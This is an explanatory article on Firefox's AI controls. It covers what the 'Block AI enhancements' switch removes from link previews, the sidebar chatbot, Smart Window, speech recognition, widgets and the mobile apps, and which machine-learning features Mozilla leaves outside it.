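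Lee gave publishers a way to refuse previews. Each preview request includes a header (a line of extra information for the server) called x-firefox-ai, and a website can check for it and decline to send the page. A server operator described drawbacks in itskaren's thread. Some of their pages take a lot of computing to generate, and instead of writing special rules for one browser, they would have preferred a standard label that authors could add to a link, like the existing "nofollow" label for search engines. They also asked what response a site should send when it refuses, which Lee's post doesn't specify. In practice, only publishers who know about the header and can configure their servers can opt out.

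### Blocking removes the card too

Blocking key points deletes the model and clears the opt-in, as blocking tab groups does. In Mozilla's April code, it also turns off `browser.ml.linkPreview.enabled`, the preference for the preview card. Holding down the mouse button on a link then no longer opens the card, and "Preview Link" disappears from the right-click menu.

The menu's name doesn't make clear that blocking the feature removes the whole preview card. Mozilla's February announcement called the same control "Link previews", which is more accurate. Removing the card makes sense for people who want no trace of AI, because the card is where Firefox offers the key points. But people also lose a tool that works without AI, even if they only turn on the switch and never look at the individual menus.

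The General page in Settings has separate checkboxes for the card and the key points, so users can choose between these combinations:

| Setting | Card | Key points |
|---|---|---|
| AI controls: Available | Yes | Only after opting in |
| AI controls: Enabled | Yes | Yes |
| AI controls: Blocked | No | No |
| General: key points unchecked | Yes | No |
| General: link previews unchecked | No | No |

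Someone who wants to keep the card but block all other AI can set "Key points in link previews" to Available, then click "Cancel" when the card offers to download the model. One user complained, though, that the "key points" heading stayed on the card after they had turned the feature off.

In the April code, Firefox always turns the link preview card on when it sets key points back to Available, even if the user had unchecked "Enable link previews" beforehand. People who don't want the card may want to check that setting again after turning the Block AI enhancements switch on and then off.

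## The chatbot in the sidebar

The other four features use on-device models, but for the chatbot, Firefox opens the website of a service such as ChatGPT in a panel next to the page. Whatever the user types there goes to the company that runs the chatbot. Mozilla calls these companies providers.

According to the Firefox 149 code that Debian distributes, the panel is a small browser inside Firefox. Mozilla adds a menu for switching providers and a "Summarize page" button, and keeps pages visited in the panel out of the browsing history. The provider supplies everything else in the panel, including the answers, and sets any limits on free use.

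### Which chatbots Firefox offers

Firefox 133 offered five chatbots, according to an early version of Mozilla's *Access AI chatbots in Firefox*. A later version of the page lists the five available in Firefox 148, which introduced the AI controls. By September 2026, Mozilla's *Choose the level of AI integration in your browser with Firefox* listed four.

| Chatbot | Company | Firefox 133 | Firefox 148 | September 2026 |
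|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ChatGPT | OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gemini | Google | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Le Chat, now Mistral Vibe | Mistral | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| HuggingChat | Hugging Face | Yes | No | No |
| Copilot | Microsoft | No | Yes | No |

Mozilla left Copilot out of the first experimental version of the chatbot sidebar, as Windows Central reported in *Firefox gets a new experimental AI feature, but shuns integrating Microsoft Copilot*. In September 2025, OMG! Ubuntu (2025) reported that Mozilla was testing Copilot. By then, HuggingChat was no longer in the sidebar. Mozilla added Copilot worldwide with Firefox 143 on 16 September, according to Mozilla's *Update AI Chatbot SUMO [Desktop V143]*.

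Copilot was available in the sidebar for eleven months. In Mozilla's *remove copilot from chatbot*, Ed Lee wrote that Copilot would stop supporting the sidebar on 18 August 2026. Mozilla was therefore reacting to Microsoft's decision, though Lee didn't give the reason for it. Mozilla hid Copilot remotely in Firefox 143 and later, then made the same change in the code of Firefox 157. Lee also considered pointing Copilot users to Smart Window, but noted that it wasn't available everywhere.

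The AI controls page named all five providers in its description of the chatbot until Firefox 157, when Mozilla corrected it by replacing the names with "multiple providers". People with slightly older versions may have read about Copilot on the page and then not found it in the menu. Anyone who had already picked Copilot would still have seen it there, because in Mozilla's April 2026 code a hidden provider stays in the menu as long as it is the user's current choice.

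Users can open a chatbot that isn't on Mozilla's list in the panel by putting its address in the preference browser.ml.chat.provider. Firefox also has a hidden "localhost" option for a chatbot that runs on the user's own computer, so the text doesn't have to go to any company. Organizations that use Firefox Enterprise can add their own chatbot and remove the others, as Mozilla's *AIChatbot* explains.

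### How people reach the chatbot

Users mainly open the chatbot with the sidebar button, which shows a sparkle until they pick a provider and that provider's icon afterward. The first click opens a screen for choosing a provider, with links to each one's terms. In the Firefox 149 code, clicking a provider's name on this screen loads its website in the panel before the user clicks "Continue". If a user clicks all four names to compare them, the browser therefore contacts all four companies.

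Mozilla's help page and its code from August 2025, six months before Firefox 148, describe several other entry points:

- Right-clicking a page brings up an "Ask ChatGPT" menu, or the equivalent for another provider. It offers ready-made prompts if the user has selected some text, and "Summarize Page" if not.
- Right-clicking a tab brings up the same menu for that tab's page.
- Right-clicking the chatbot's icon in the sidebar also lists the prompts.
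- Selecting text makes a small sparkle button appear nearby. Pointing at it opens the list of prompts.
- The "Summarize page" button is at the bottom of the panel.

A prompt is an instruction to a chatbot. Firefox has four, which the current version of Mozilla's *Access AI chatbots in Firefox* gives in full:

| Prompt | What it asks the chatbot to do |
|---|---|
| Summarize | Write a short, precise summary with headings and bullet points |
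| Explain this | Explain the main ideas in simple words, with examples |
| Quiz me | Ask questions of different kinds, waiting for an answer before each new one |
| Proofread | List the spelling and grammar mistakes, then give a corrected text |

Each prompt opens with a sentence that contains the page's title and the selected text. A user who asks for help with one paragraph of an online document called "Resignation letter" therefore also sends the title. Firefox stores the prompts in preferences, so users can rewrite them in about:config.

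The right-click menu has its own option for removing the chatbot, but in the August 2025 code, removing it could take two attempts. The first only cleared the provider, which turned "Ask ChatGPT" into a general item for choosing a chatbot. The user then had to remove that item too.

### What happens when someone summarizes a page

In the first experimental version, the chatbot couldn't see the open page, so users had to paste in its address. Now Firefox passes the text along. Suppose someone who has chosen ChatGPT is reading a long article and clicks "Summarize page". In Mozilla's August 2025 code, Firefox then does the following:

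1. It extracts the readable text from the open page, on the user's computer.
2. It combines the text with the page's title and the Summarize instructions to make one long prompt.
3. If the article is over the limit for ChatGPT, it cuts off the end.
4. It adds the whole prompt to the end of ChatGPT's web address and loads that address in the panel.
5. OpenAI's servers receive the prompt, and ChatGPT's answer appears in the panel.

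In step 4, Firefox puts the prompt in the chatbot's web address, just as a link to a page of search results contains the search words. For Gemini, Firefox sends the prompt in a request header instead.

The limits exist because a web address can't be indefinitely long. According to a comment in the code, going over them causes server errors. Firefox keeps a safety margin by allowing 85 percent of each provider's maximum, minus 500 characters. For an English article with about six characters per word, including spaces, that works out as follows:

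| Chatbot | Characters of page text | Words, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 37,800 | 6,300 |
| Claude | 11,500 | 1,900 |
| Le Chat | 10,800 | 1,800 |
| ChatGPT | 7,400 | 1,200 |
| Copilot | 2,300 | 380 |

ChatGPT would have received less than half of a 3,000-word article, and Copilot little more than the introduction. Firefox warns the user when a page is too long, but a summary of the first 1,200 words can still look like a summary of the whole page. The limits don't reflect how much the chatbots can read, so someone who wants a summary of a long page may get a better one by pasting the text into the chatbot.

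### Whose privacy terms apply

Once the text reaches the provider, what happens to it depends on the provider's terms of service and privacy policy, and sometimes on the user's settings with that provider. According to Mozilla's help page, some chatbots have an anonymous mode and others let people delete their conversations. The provider also collects the same data it would if the user opened its site in an ordinary tab.

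This matters most for pages behind a login. Link previews normally can't reach such pages, but Firefox summarizes a page by sending the provider the text from the user's open tab, which could be an email or a medical record. Mozilla recommends not sharing personal information with chatbots, but a button labeled "Summarize page" makes it easy to forget that clicking it can do so.

Mozilla doesn't receive the page or the conversation, but it does record usage statistics. In the August 2025 code, these include the provider, the prompt, the length of the text and the entry point the user clicked.

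In its September 2026 post, Mozilla argued that browsers with a single built-in chatbot can "concentrate data sharing", while Firefox lets people review several companies' policies and choose a chatbot. This helps people who already trust or pay for a particular provider. But it leaves users to read and compare the policies themselves, and Mozilla makes no promises about what any of the companies will do.

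### The "Ask AI" item that stayed after blocking

While Mozilla was testing the AI controls, blocking the chatbot removed it from the sidebar but left an "Ask AI" item in the right-click menu for pages. The controls were changing browser.ml.chat.enabled, the preference for the sidebar, but not browser.ml.chat.page, the preference for the page menu.

Lee reported the problem in Mozilla's *blocking chatbot should also hide page entrypoint* at the end of January 2026 and fixed it within about a day by making the controls turn off both preferences. The fix was due in Firefox 149, but Mozilla also added it to the 148 beta, and testers confirmed that it worked in the tenth beta. The general release of Firefox 148 therefore included the fix.

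The same pair of preferences had caused trouble for Mozilla before. In Mozilla's *"Ask an AI Chatbot" context menu is not hidden*, a Firefox 144 user reported that they had set three AI preferences to "false", including browser.ml.chat.enabled, and still saw "Ask an AI Chatbot" when they right-clicked a page. The item hadn't been there in Firefox 143. The policy that lets administrators turn off the chatbot also left the item in the menu, a problem that mkaply described in Mozilla's *Chatbot policy doesn't turn off context menu* and fixed in Firefox 146, 145 and ESR 140.

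Other ways to open the chatbot had also remained after people tried to turn it off. In December 2024, a tester found that a keyboard shortcut opened it in Nightly even though the feature was off (Mozilla's *AI chatbot shortcut should be disabled*). Firefox 136 fixed that. In early 2025, someone told Mozilla that they couldn't find a way to remove an "Ask Le Chat Mistral" item. The person who replied told them to turn on the sidebar, which they didn't use, then open its settings and uncheck the chatbot. The same person conceded that this was "complicated and completely unclear".

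The chatbot has more entry points than any of the other four features, and Mozilla added them at different times, controlled by different preferences. One menu that turns them all off is a clear improvement.

### What blocking removes and what it can't

Blocking the chatbot removes its sidebar button, the right-click menus, the sparkle button on selected text and the prompts. In the August 2025 code, Firefox also closes an open chatbot panel when browser.ml.chat.enabled changes to "false".

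People who only want to see less of the chatbot can hide the sparkle button using the list of prompts it opens, or uncheck "AI chatbot" in the sidebar's settings. In the newer version of the sidebar, unchecking it also removes the chatbot's right-click menu for pages, according to the August 2025 code. To keep only the chatbot, users follow the same steps as for translation but choose a provider from the chatbot's menu.

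Blocking doesn't affect anything the provider already has. Earlier conversations stay on the provider's servers until the user deletes them there or the provider does, and the user's account stays open.

Blocking the sidebar chatbot also doesn't stop anyone from using the same chatbot in an ordinary Firefox tab. ChatGPT, Claude and the others are websites, and Mozilla explicitly excludes the sites people choose to visit from the AI controls. Blocking translation removes Firefox's translator, but blocking the chatbot removes only the panel and its shortcuts, so a user can still copy a paragraph into ChatGPT in another tab. That is probably enough for a person who doesn't want to see AI in the browser. A parent or employer who wants to keep people from using ChatGPT has to block the website itself.

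## Whether the switch covers features added after Firefox 148

Mozilla has repeated its promise that the AI controls will cover future features. On its support page, Mozilla says that new generative AI features "will also be covered by AI controls". On 2 September 2026, seven months after the first announcement, Mozilla described the controls as a place to block "current and future AI features and related pop-ups".

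By November, three more desktop features had joined the original five in Mozilla's documentation for administrators:

| Feature | Joined the AI controls | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Smart Window | By Firefox 149 | Gradual beta from Firefox 150, in a few countries |
| Speech recognition | Between April and November 2026 | Still on Mozilla's list of upcoming features in October |
| Custom widgets | Firefox 162 | Experiment that users turn on in Firefox Labs |

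### What Mozilla has to do for each new feature

The switch can't recognize an AI feature by itself. In Mozilla's April 2026 code, it works through a fixed list of features that developers maintain by hand. To cover a new feature fully, they have to:

1. add it to the list
2. give it an AI controls preference
3. write the code that hides it and deletes any on-device models
4. add a menu to the AI controls page
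5. add its name to the confirmation dialog.

If developers forgot only the last step, the switch would still work, but the dialog would leave out the feature. Forgetting the first step, registering the feature, would be more serious. For example, if Mozilla released a tool for rewriting emails without registering it, the tool's button would appear even with the switch on, unless its developers had written a separate check.

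Mozilla can therefore keep its promise only by registering every new generative feature before releasing it. Encouragingly, the documentation suggests that Mozilla designed the three newer features to work with the controls from the start. It lists only AI controls preferences for them, while for the original five it lists older preferences, such as browser.translations.enable, that the controls also have to change.

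### What Smart Window does

Smart Window is a type of browser window with a built-in AI assistant. The assistant can summarize pages, compare products in different tabs, find a page the user visited last week, and group or close tabs on request. Users need a Mozilla account to use Smart Window. They can still open ordinary windows, which Mozilla now calls Classic Windows.

Smart Window's assistant can look through a user's tabs and history, which the sidebar chatbot can't do. According to Mozilla's *Get started with Smart Window*, the assistant has access to the page on the screen, other tabs the user adds to a question, and any browsing history the user asks about. It has no access to Private Windows, passwords, payment information, unread emails or files on the device. It automatically uses the current page when someone asks a question in the sidebar, and that presumably includes an email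 open on the screen.

Mozilla's *Smart Window Privacy Notice* gives the example of someone who asks the assistant to compare five pairs of black sneakers they looked at last week. The request goes through these steps:

1. An on-device model decides whether the question calls for a chat or an ordinary web search.
2. For a chat, the assistant checks the page titles and addresses in the user's history, opens relevant pages in the background and extracts what it needs.
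3. Firefox sends the question and this material to a Mozilla server.
4. Mozilla forwards the request to an outside model. The company running it sees Mozilla's IP address instead of the user's.
5. If the model needs more information, Mozilla sends a query to Exa, a search company.
6. The answer appears in the chat.

Mozilla says neither it nor the model companies store the chats, which stay on the user's device. That is a stronger commitment than it makes for the sidebar chatbot, where each provider's terms apply. But text from the sneaker pages still leaves the computer, which doesn't happen with the four on-device features.

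The assistant can also use "memories", which are notes about the user's interests. If someone searches for vegan restaurants and asks whether Oreos are vegan, Smart Window may record an interest in veganism. By default, a Mozilla server generates these notes from the user's chats and browsing, sends them to the user's device and keeps no copy.

Memories can now also draw on browsing in Classic Windows, although Mozilla told the first users it invited from a waitlist that regular windows would work exactly as before. What people see in those windows has not changed. It's FOSS found that the options to learn from chats and from browsing were both ticked by default during setup, so people who opt in to Smart Window have to opt out of memories if they don't want them.

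### Which models power Smart Window

According to Mozilla's *Model choices in Smart Window*, users could choose from three models in May 2026: Google's gemini-2.5-flash-lite ("Fast"), Alibaba's Qwen3-235B ("Flexible") and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B ("Personalized"). Qwen3-235B has 235 billion parameters, about 650 times as many as the model that writes key points, so it is far too big to run on an ordinary laptop. Rudra (2026) reports in *Bonjour! Firefox Smart Window Users Now Get to Use a French AI* that Mozilla added Mistral Small 4, a French company's model, in September.

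Mozilla pays to run these models and sets a daily limit on chats. Users can also connect their own model. Their requests then bypass Mozilla's server, and if another company runs the model, that company's privacy terms apply. Mozilla's April code also accepts a model on the user's own computer, where the model's processing would stay.

Smart Window needs some on-device models, including the one that distinguishes chats from searches. On computers with less than 4 GB of available memory, the assistant doesn't use memories and may be worse at searching the history.

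### Whether people who had turned on the switch were spared Smart Window

Mozilla added Smart Window to the controls before most people could use it. Its engineers created a section for it in the AI settings while preparing Firefox 148, but people using that version saw only the original five menus. The engineers redesigned the section for Firefox 149 (yjamora, *update new design to smart window about:preferences section in ai features*). They also removed a separate preference for the section, as Mardak requested in *remove separate smartwindow.preferences.enabled pref*. Mardak expected that users would soon be able to block Smart Window, alone or with the switch, and "still be able to turn it back on".

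Smart Window's gradual rollout began in the United States and Canada with Firefox 150. Anyone who had turned on the switch in Firefox 148 didn't need to do anything to block it, because new features inherit the "blocked" setting. According to Mozilla's help page, Smart Window "will already be blocked" for these users. They shouldn't see any way to open it except its menu on the AI controls page.

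Mozilla's March 2026 test checks that this menu stays visible when Smart Window is Blocked but disappears when the feature is turned off in Firefox's preferences. Mozilla is adding countries gradually. France followed in September, and Mozilla told forum users it planned to add the United Kingdom and Germany later in 2026 and other large European markets in 2027. A German user who turned on the switch in February may not see a Smart Window menu for months, but when it appears, it should already be set to Blocked.

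Someone who blocked the original five features one by one and left the switch off had no AI features in Firefox 148, just like someone who had used the switch. But under the rules in the April code, Smart Window would have arrived as Available for the first person, because only the switch affects later features.

Smart Window's menu also works slightly differently from the others. Until users accept the terms of use, it offers only Available and Blocked, with a link for activating the feature, so they can't opt in through the menu alone. After they accept, Enabled replaces Available.

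Anyone who has tried Smart Window may want to delete their chats and memories before blocking it. Mozilla explains on its help page how to delete them, but doesn't say whether blocking Smart Window also deletes them. In the April code, setting Smart Window to Blocked hides the button for personalizing it on the AI controls page, which could make any remaining memories harder to find.

### Speech recognition

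Speech recognition lets a website turn a user's speech into text. A language-learning site might use it to check pronunciation. Websites request it through the Web Speech API, a standard set of commands that Chrome has partly supported for years. *Speech Recognition API*, a page on the browser-support tracker Can I use, lists it as disabled by default in Firefox versions 22 to 152.

Mozilla's new version runs on the user's computer with Parakeet, a speech recognition model. Mozilla's engineers took the software for running it from an open-source project, using a version from June 2026. Mozilla's *HWInference* describes what happens when a site asks to recognize French:

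1. Firefox checks whether the French model is already on the computer.
2. If it isn't, Firefox asks the user for permission to download it. The website can't answer on the user's behalf.
3. The sound goes to a separate Firefox process, which runs the model.
4. That process returns the text to the website.

In its October roadmap, *See what's next for Firefox*, Mozilla promises speech to text "with no data leaving the device". The recording stays on the computer during recognition, but the website receives the text and can send it anywhere, so users still have to trust the site with what they say.

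The April code had six features, and speech recognition wasn't among them. On 2 September, eWeek's *Firefox 155 Expands AI, but Enterprise Controls Still Have Mobile Gaps* (2026) also reported six in the administrators' policy. On 7 October, Mozilla listed speech to text as an upcoming desktop feature, so it probably hadn't reached most people by then. Mozilla's November documentation lists eight features, including speech recognition.

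The control is useful here because a website, not the user, starts the process. Without it, someone who had blocked all of Firefox's AI could visit a site and be asked to download a model. If Mozilla removes prompts for blocked features as promised, the switch should prevent that.

### Custom widgets

A widget is a small panel that does one job, such as showing the weather on Firefox's new tab page. AI generates custom widgets for the user in a tool called Widget Studio. The administrators' documentation doesn't specify which model makes them or where it runs, so it is too early to compare their privacy with that of the other features.

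The policy has covered custom widgets since Firefox 162. The widgets are still experimental in that version, and users have to opt in through Firefox Labs. An administrator who turns off Firefox Labs also disables the widgets.

Mozilla has thus given even an experiment its own control. But administrators who have blocked individual features, instead of using the policy's Default key, need to check the list again whenever Mozilla adds a feature. Administrators may also need to look beyond the documentation's descriptions, since it describes Smart Window as "AI-powered window arrangement features" without mentioning there that the assistant can read pages and browsing history.

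### Separate controls on phones

The February announcement covered only the desktop browser. Mozilla added AI controls to Firefox on phones on 19 May, according to its post *AI controls are here for Firefox mobile*, after testing them in the Nightly version of Firefox 151 for Android. By then, Firefox had offered AI page summaries on phones for about eight months. People who had read about a "kill switch" for Firefox could easily have expected it to work on their phones, although Mozilla hadn't broken its promise.

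On Android, the controls cover page translation, voice search and Shake to Summarize, which summarizes a page when the user shakes the phone. Mozilla's *Control AI features in Firefox for Android* says the controls also stop notifications promoting AI and, after a restart of Firefox, remove the user from AI experiments. Features are either Available or Blocked, with no Enabled option. As on the desktop, the Block AI enhancements switch also applies to future features.

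The iPhone version covers page summaries and translations. How Firefox makes a summary depends on the phone:

- **iPhone 15 Pro or later with iOS 26 or later:** Apple Intelligence, Apple's own AI system, writes the summary on the phone.
- **Other supported devices:** Firefox uses Mistral Small 3.1, a model that runs on servers Mozilla provides.

Someone with an iPhone 14 therefore sends an article to a server to get a summary, while someone with a newer phone doesn't. Mozilla chose Mistral's model because it is fast and inexpensive, writes good summaries and has open weights, meaning anyone can download it. The iPhone settings described in iDownloadBlog's *How to turn off AI features in Firefox on iOS and computer* let people turn page summaries on or off, but not choose whether the phone or the server writes them. People with older phones who don't want to send pages to a server have to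 do without summaries.

Companies can't necessarily enforce these settings on employees' phones. eWeek found no mobile equivalent of the desktop policy in Mozilla's public documentation.

### Features that may have escaped the controls

On the desktop, the known failures involved leftover menu items, such as "Ask AI" and "Translate...", and Mozilla treated both as bugs. None of the three newer features seems to have reached the general public before Mozilla added a control for it.

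The AI controls in Firefox for iPhone may not cover a feature called Quick Answers. Mozilla's October roadmap lists it under AI and mentions "upcoming improvements" to it, including follow-up conversations, so the feature seems to exist already. However, neither eWeek nor iDownloadBlog includes it among the features that the iPhone controls cover. Mozilla may have added a setting since those articles came out, or the feature may not have reached everyone. People who want to avoid Quick Answers can check for it in the app.

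Mozilla can also expand a feature that already has a control. The roadmap includes letting Smart Window fill out forms and alert users when a web page changes. Blocking Smart Window should block both additions without any new registration. But the AI controls page has only one menu for all of Smart Window, so someone who allows it for summaries can't use that menu to block form filling. Mozilla says the assistant will fill out forms when the user asks, so people can avoid this by not asking.

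## Where Mozilla draws the line between generative AI and traditional machine learning

Mozilla's promise to cover later features applies only to generative AI. Firefox also uses machine learning that Mozilla doesn't count as generative, and connects people to other companies' AI. Most of these features keep working after someone turns on Block AI enhancements.

### Mozilla's rule

Mozilla says on its support page that the AI controls are for "tools that produce summaries, name suggestions, or other AI-driven outputs". They exclude systems that "classify, rank, or personalize an experience", along with anything third parties control, such as websites and search engines.

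When a system classifies, ranks or personalizes, the possible answers exist before the model runs. A generative model builds its answer, usually one word or part of a word at a time, and may produce a sentence nobody has written before.

The rest of the rule is looser, because "other AI-driven outputs" could describe almost anything, including a ranked list. Mozilla also describes generative AI as a recent category that uses "large-scale models". But size is a poor test for Firefox, because its translation models are tiny compared with a chatbot's and Mozilla still put translation in the controls.

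Mozilla doesn't always mention that the limit is to generative AI. In its February announcement, it promised a place to block generative AI features, but in its September post it left out "generative" and promised one for "current and future AI features". The name "Block AI enhancements" also leaves out the word, so someone who reads only the label could reasonably expect the switch to turn off all the AI in Firefox.

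### What stays on

The table lists what the switch leaves alone and how to turn it off separately.

| What stays on | How to turn it off |
|---|---|
| Recommended stories on the new tab page | The new tab page's customization panel |
| Address bar suggestions | Checkboxes for each type in Settings; for the machine learning, `browser.urlbar.quicksuggest.mlEnabled` |
| History search by meaning | `places.semanticHistory.featureGate` |
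| Google Lens image search | `browser.search.visualSearch.featureGate`, or a default search engine other than Google |
| AI answers from search engines | Another search engine, or the search engine's own settings |
| AI on websites | No Firefox setting |
| Extensions that use outside AI services | Disable or remove the extension in the Add-ons Manager |

The names in code type are preferences, which users set to "false" in about:config. All Things How's *How to Kill Every AI Feature in Firefox for Good* lists them.

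None of these was among the six features in Mozilla's April 2026 code or the two Mozilla had added to the AI controls by November.

Mozilla's 2024 instructions listed separate checkboxes for address bar suggestions from browsing history, bookmarks, open tabs, shortcuts, search engines, the web and sponsors. Many of these suggestions come from ordinary matching of what the user types, so someone who only wants to avoid machine learning doesn't need to turn them all off.

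Google Lens is easy to mistake for one of Firefox's own AI features because it appears in Firefox's right-click menu, but Google processes the image. Mozilla added it in Firefox 144 to let users identify objects, find similar products or translate the text in a picture. Users who have Google as their default search engine can right-click an image and choose "Search with Google Lens". Someone who has blocked page translation in Firefox can therefore still use Google Lens to translate text in an image.

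The sidebar chatbot works in much the same way, with Firefox supplying the button and panel and another company supplying the AI, yet Mozilla's AI controls cover it. The best defense of the difference is that many users would lose the search engine they rely on if the switch removed every one that shows AI answers. That is a good reason to leave Google Search alone, but a weaker one for leaving out Google Lens, which has its own preference, or Perplexity, which Mozilla advertised in the same release as offering "AI-powered answers".

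### Guides that promise to turn off more

All Things How recommends about:config as the more thorough method and lists 26 preferences. Most belong to features that the switch already blocks, so only the three in the table are useful additions.

The list also sets the AI controls preference for translation to "blocked" but omits `browser.translations.enable`, the older preference that the translation feature checked in Mozilla's April code. Someone who followed the list without using the switch would probably still have translation. It is safer to turn on the switch first and then change the preferences for the excluded features.

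All Things How also suggests putting the preferences in a file called user.js, which Firefox reads each time it starts. This keeps the excluded features off after an update. But if the file also contains AI controls preferences, it will undo changes the user makes on the AI controls page. For example, someone who adds the translation preference and later sets the Translations menu to Available will find it Blocked again after a restart.

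The AI controls cover what runs in the browser, and no preference affects the AI that people use to make Firefox. Enzor-DeMeo mentions that Mozilla sorts bug reports with machine learning. Alex Kontos, who develops Waterfox, wrote in September 2026 that large language models had found more than 423 security bugs in Firefox, which over 100 volunteers helped to patch (Kontos (2026), in *Where Waterfox stands on AI and LLMs*). Some Waterfox users wanted him to leave out changes made with AI, but he refused because that would mean giving up security fixes. Someone who objects to AI-assisted code would have to find different software, if any exists.

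### What a network test can show

Mozilla's code shows what the switch is supposed to do. *Thin Line* (Quabeck, 2026), the cover story of Linux Magazine's August issue, examined the data that Firefox sends and receives.

Quabeck used Wireshark, a program that records the traffic entering and leaving a computer. Browsers encrypt most of this traffic with the TLS standard, so a recording alone shows which servers Firefox contacts and how much data it exchanges with them. Quabeck also decrypted the traffic to read its contents and ran controlled tests.

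The tests covered trackers and advertising as well as the switch, and Quabeck did not compare Firefox with other browsers. Quabeck reported problems but wrote that they are "not confined to a single browser or company". Quabeck thought Mozilla had invited the scrutiny by presenting Firefox as better than other browsers at protecting privacy. A problem with trackers wouldn't mean the switch had failed, because Mozilla never offered it as protection against them.

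This method works well for the sidebar chatbot and Smart Window, which send text to servers. If the tester turns on the switch and browses ordinary pages, the recording should show no prompts sent to a chatbot company and no model downloads for blocked features. Even one such request would be strong evidence of a fault, especially if the tester could read its contents.

Wireshark is much less useful for on-device models. Once Firefox has downloaded a model, running it needs no network traffic, so the history search could process years of browsing without appearing in a recording. A tester would have to monitor processor use instead, which is how people noticed the Inference process in August 2025, or check the On-device AI tab for models that should no longer be there.

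Traffic that continues after blocking isn't necessarily related to AI, because Firefox also contacts Mozilla's servers to check for updates and send usage statistics. Even if a test found no AI traffic, the result would apply only to the version tested, since Mozilla has to connect each new feature to the switch by hand.

### How well the rule fits

The next table applies the rule to the features on both sides of the line. "Generates" means the feature produces something new, and "selects" means it picks from things that already exist.

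| Feature | What it does | In the AI controls? |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | Generates text in another language | Yes |
| PDF alt text | Generates a description | Yes |
| Tab group names | Generates a short name | Yes |
| Tab suggestions | Selects open tabs | Yes |
| Key points | Generates short sentences | Yes |
| Sidebar chatbot | Generates answers on another company's servers | Yes |
| Smart Window | Generates answers and acts on tabs | Yes |
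| Custom widgets | Generates small panels | Yes |
| Speech recognition | Generates a transcript | Yes |
| History search by meaning | Selects visited pages | No |
| Address bar suggestions | Selects pages and searches | No |
| New tab recommendations | Selects stories | No |
| Google Lens | Finds matches and answers on Google's servers | No |
| AI answers from search engines | Generates answers on another company's servers | No |

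Tab suggestions are the only clear exception. The sidebar chatbot is a partial exception because it is generative but a third party runs it. Mozilla's and Enzor-DeMeo's statements also leave room for argument about translation and speech recognition.

### Translation

Mozilla says on its support page that Firefox translates pages with "generative AI". In August 2026, Enzor-DeMeo wrote that most people valued features like translation, "which is machine learning", and contrasted it with features that felt closer to generative AI. Eight days later, in a September post, Mozilla listed "AI translations" first among the features that people can turn on and off.

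Both labels can be correct. In the same essay, Enzor-DeMeo describes generative AI as a subset of machine learning that "creates new, often derivative content". By the chief executive's definition, translation is generative, because Firefox's model produces new sentences derived from those on the page.

The essay is closer to how people use the word. A translator has little freedom, since the author has already decided what to say. If someone asks a chatbot for a birthday poem, it has to come up with the content as well as the wording. People who dislike AI writing are mostly thinking of cases like the poem, and many of them have used online translators for years.

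Including translation in the AI controls is the safer choice. If it doesn't belong there, people who want it have to make an exception, which takes a few clicks and a download. But if Mozilla had wrongly left it out, people who wanted no AI couldn't have blocked it there, and some wouldn't have known to look for it elsewhere.

### Tab suggestions and history search

Treating tab suggestions and history search differently is harder to justify. Both use embeddings to find text with a similar meaning, and neither writes anything. A history search for "eggplant recipes", for example, could find an article that only uses the word "aubergine".

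According to Mozilla's support page, Firefox uses "generative ML" to name a tab group and "generative AI" to find related tabs. These labels add to the confusion because Mozilla doesn't explain the difference there. Naming a group involves writing, but finding related tabs is a ranking task, which Mozilla's rule excludes.

Mozilla most likely classifies each feature as a whole. It released tab suggestions and group names together as "AI-enhanced tab groups", and people consent to both on the same screen. Anyone who blocked that feature and still saw a button for suggesting tabs would think the block had failed. History search is less obviously an AI feature because it adds results to the address bar, which people already use to search their history.

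That is a sensible way to design a menu, but the same ability can end up on either side of the line. Smart Window also helps people find a page they visited earlier when they can't remember its address or the words they searched for. The switch blocks this ability along with the rest of Smart Window but leaves the address bar's version on.

Privacy doesn't explain the difference either, because both features run on the user's computer, and a browsing history usually reveals more than the tabs open in one window.

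### Speech recognition

People spent years asking Mozilla for speech recognition on websites before it was ready. A community manager eventually announced on Mozilla's forum that it was in development, with Firefox 155 or 156 as the target. A web app developer in that discussion, whose apps include some for guided meditation, had been telling visitors to use Chrome because Firefox couldn't recognize spoken commands such as "next step".

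A transcript is new text in one sense, because the model builds it piece by piece and can write words that nobody said. But a perfect transcript adds nothing to what the speaker said, so transcription is even more constrained than translation. It could also count as classification, since the model decides which words a sound represents.

Mozilla resolved the question by giving the feature a control, which matches its approach on Android, where the AI controls cover voice search. On the forum, one person wanted strict permissions, and perhaps an opt-in, because the feature uses the microphone. Another would accept it only if it ran on the device and didn't use up the memory and processor. The people in the discussion weren't concerned with whether it was generative. Their reasons for wanting limits are good reasons to offer a control, but they apply equally to some of the features Mozilla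 leaves out.

### Which explanation fits best

How new a feature is explains Mozilla's line worst. The controls don't cover history search, which Mozilla was testing in the summer of 2025, when tab suggestions were new, or Google Lens and Perplexity, which it added that autumn. Yet they do cover translation, which reached everyone in 2023.

User objections are a better guide to what the switch covers, but they also fail in important cases. A former Mozilla employee, writing on hidde.blog in December 2025, found translation, alt text and tab grouping fairly sensible and was less convinced by chat and summaries, but the switch covers all of them. The writer also objected to the AI summaries that Google shows in search results by default, which the switch doesn't affect. In August 2025, users complained about processor use and blamed AI tab groups, but Mozilla traced the problem to history search,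 which the switch leaves on.

Enzor-DeMeo reports that people were more likely to turn off features that felt closer to generative AI, and believes that "the act of creation" is partly what divides people. This is evidence of what people choose, but they may have other reasons for choosing it. Translation solves a problem many people already have, while a sidebar chatbot duplicates a website they can open in a tab. The chatbot also sends text to another company. People might turn it off for either reason without caring whether it creates anything.

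Technique best explains where Mozilla draws the line, if it means what a feature does with its model rather than which kind of model it uses. Embeddings are on both sides of the line, and small on-device models probably are too. But the AI controls cover all of Firefox's own features that write or build something, and none that only select, except tab suggestions. That exception exists because Mozilla put two functions in one menu.

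### Waterfox's narrower line

Kontos draws the line at large language models. Waterfox won't include them, mainly because they may send people's browsing data to other companies. He thinks even a model on the user's own computer can be a privacy risk unless the browser's developer built it from scratch.

Waterfox allows other machine learning. Kontos says the browser has had translation for over seven years, and praises alt text for helping people with low vision. All Things How recommends Waterfox to people who want "zero AI code in the browser", but that description is accurate only if translation doesn't count as AI.

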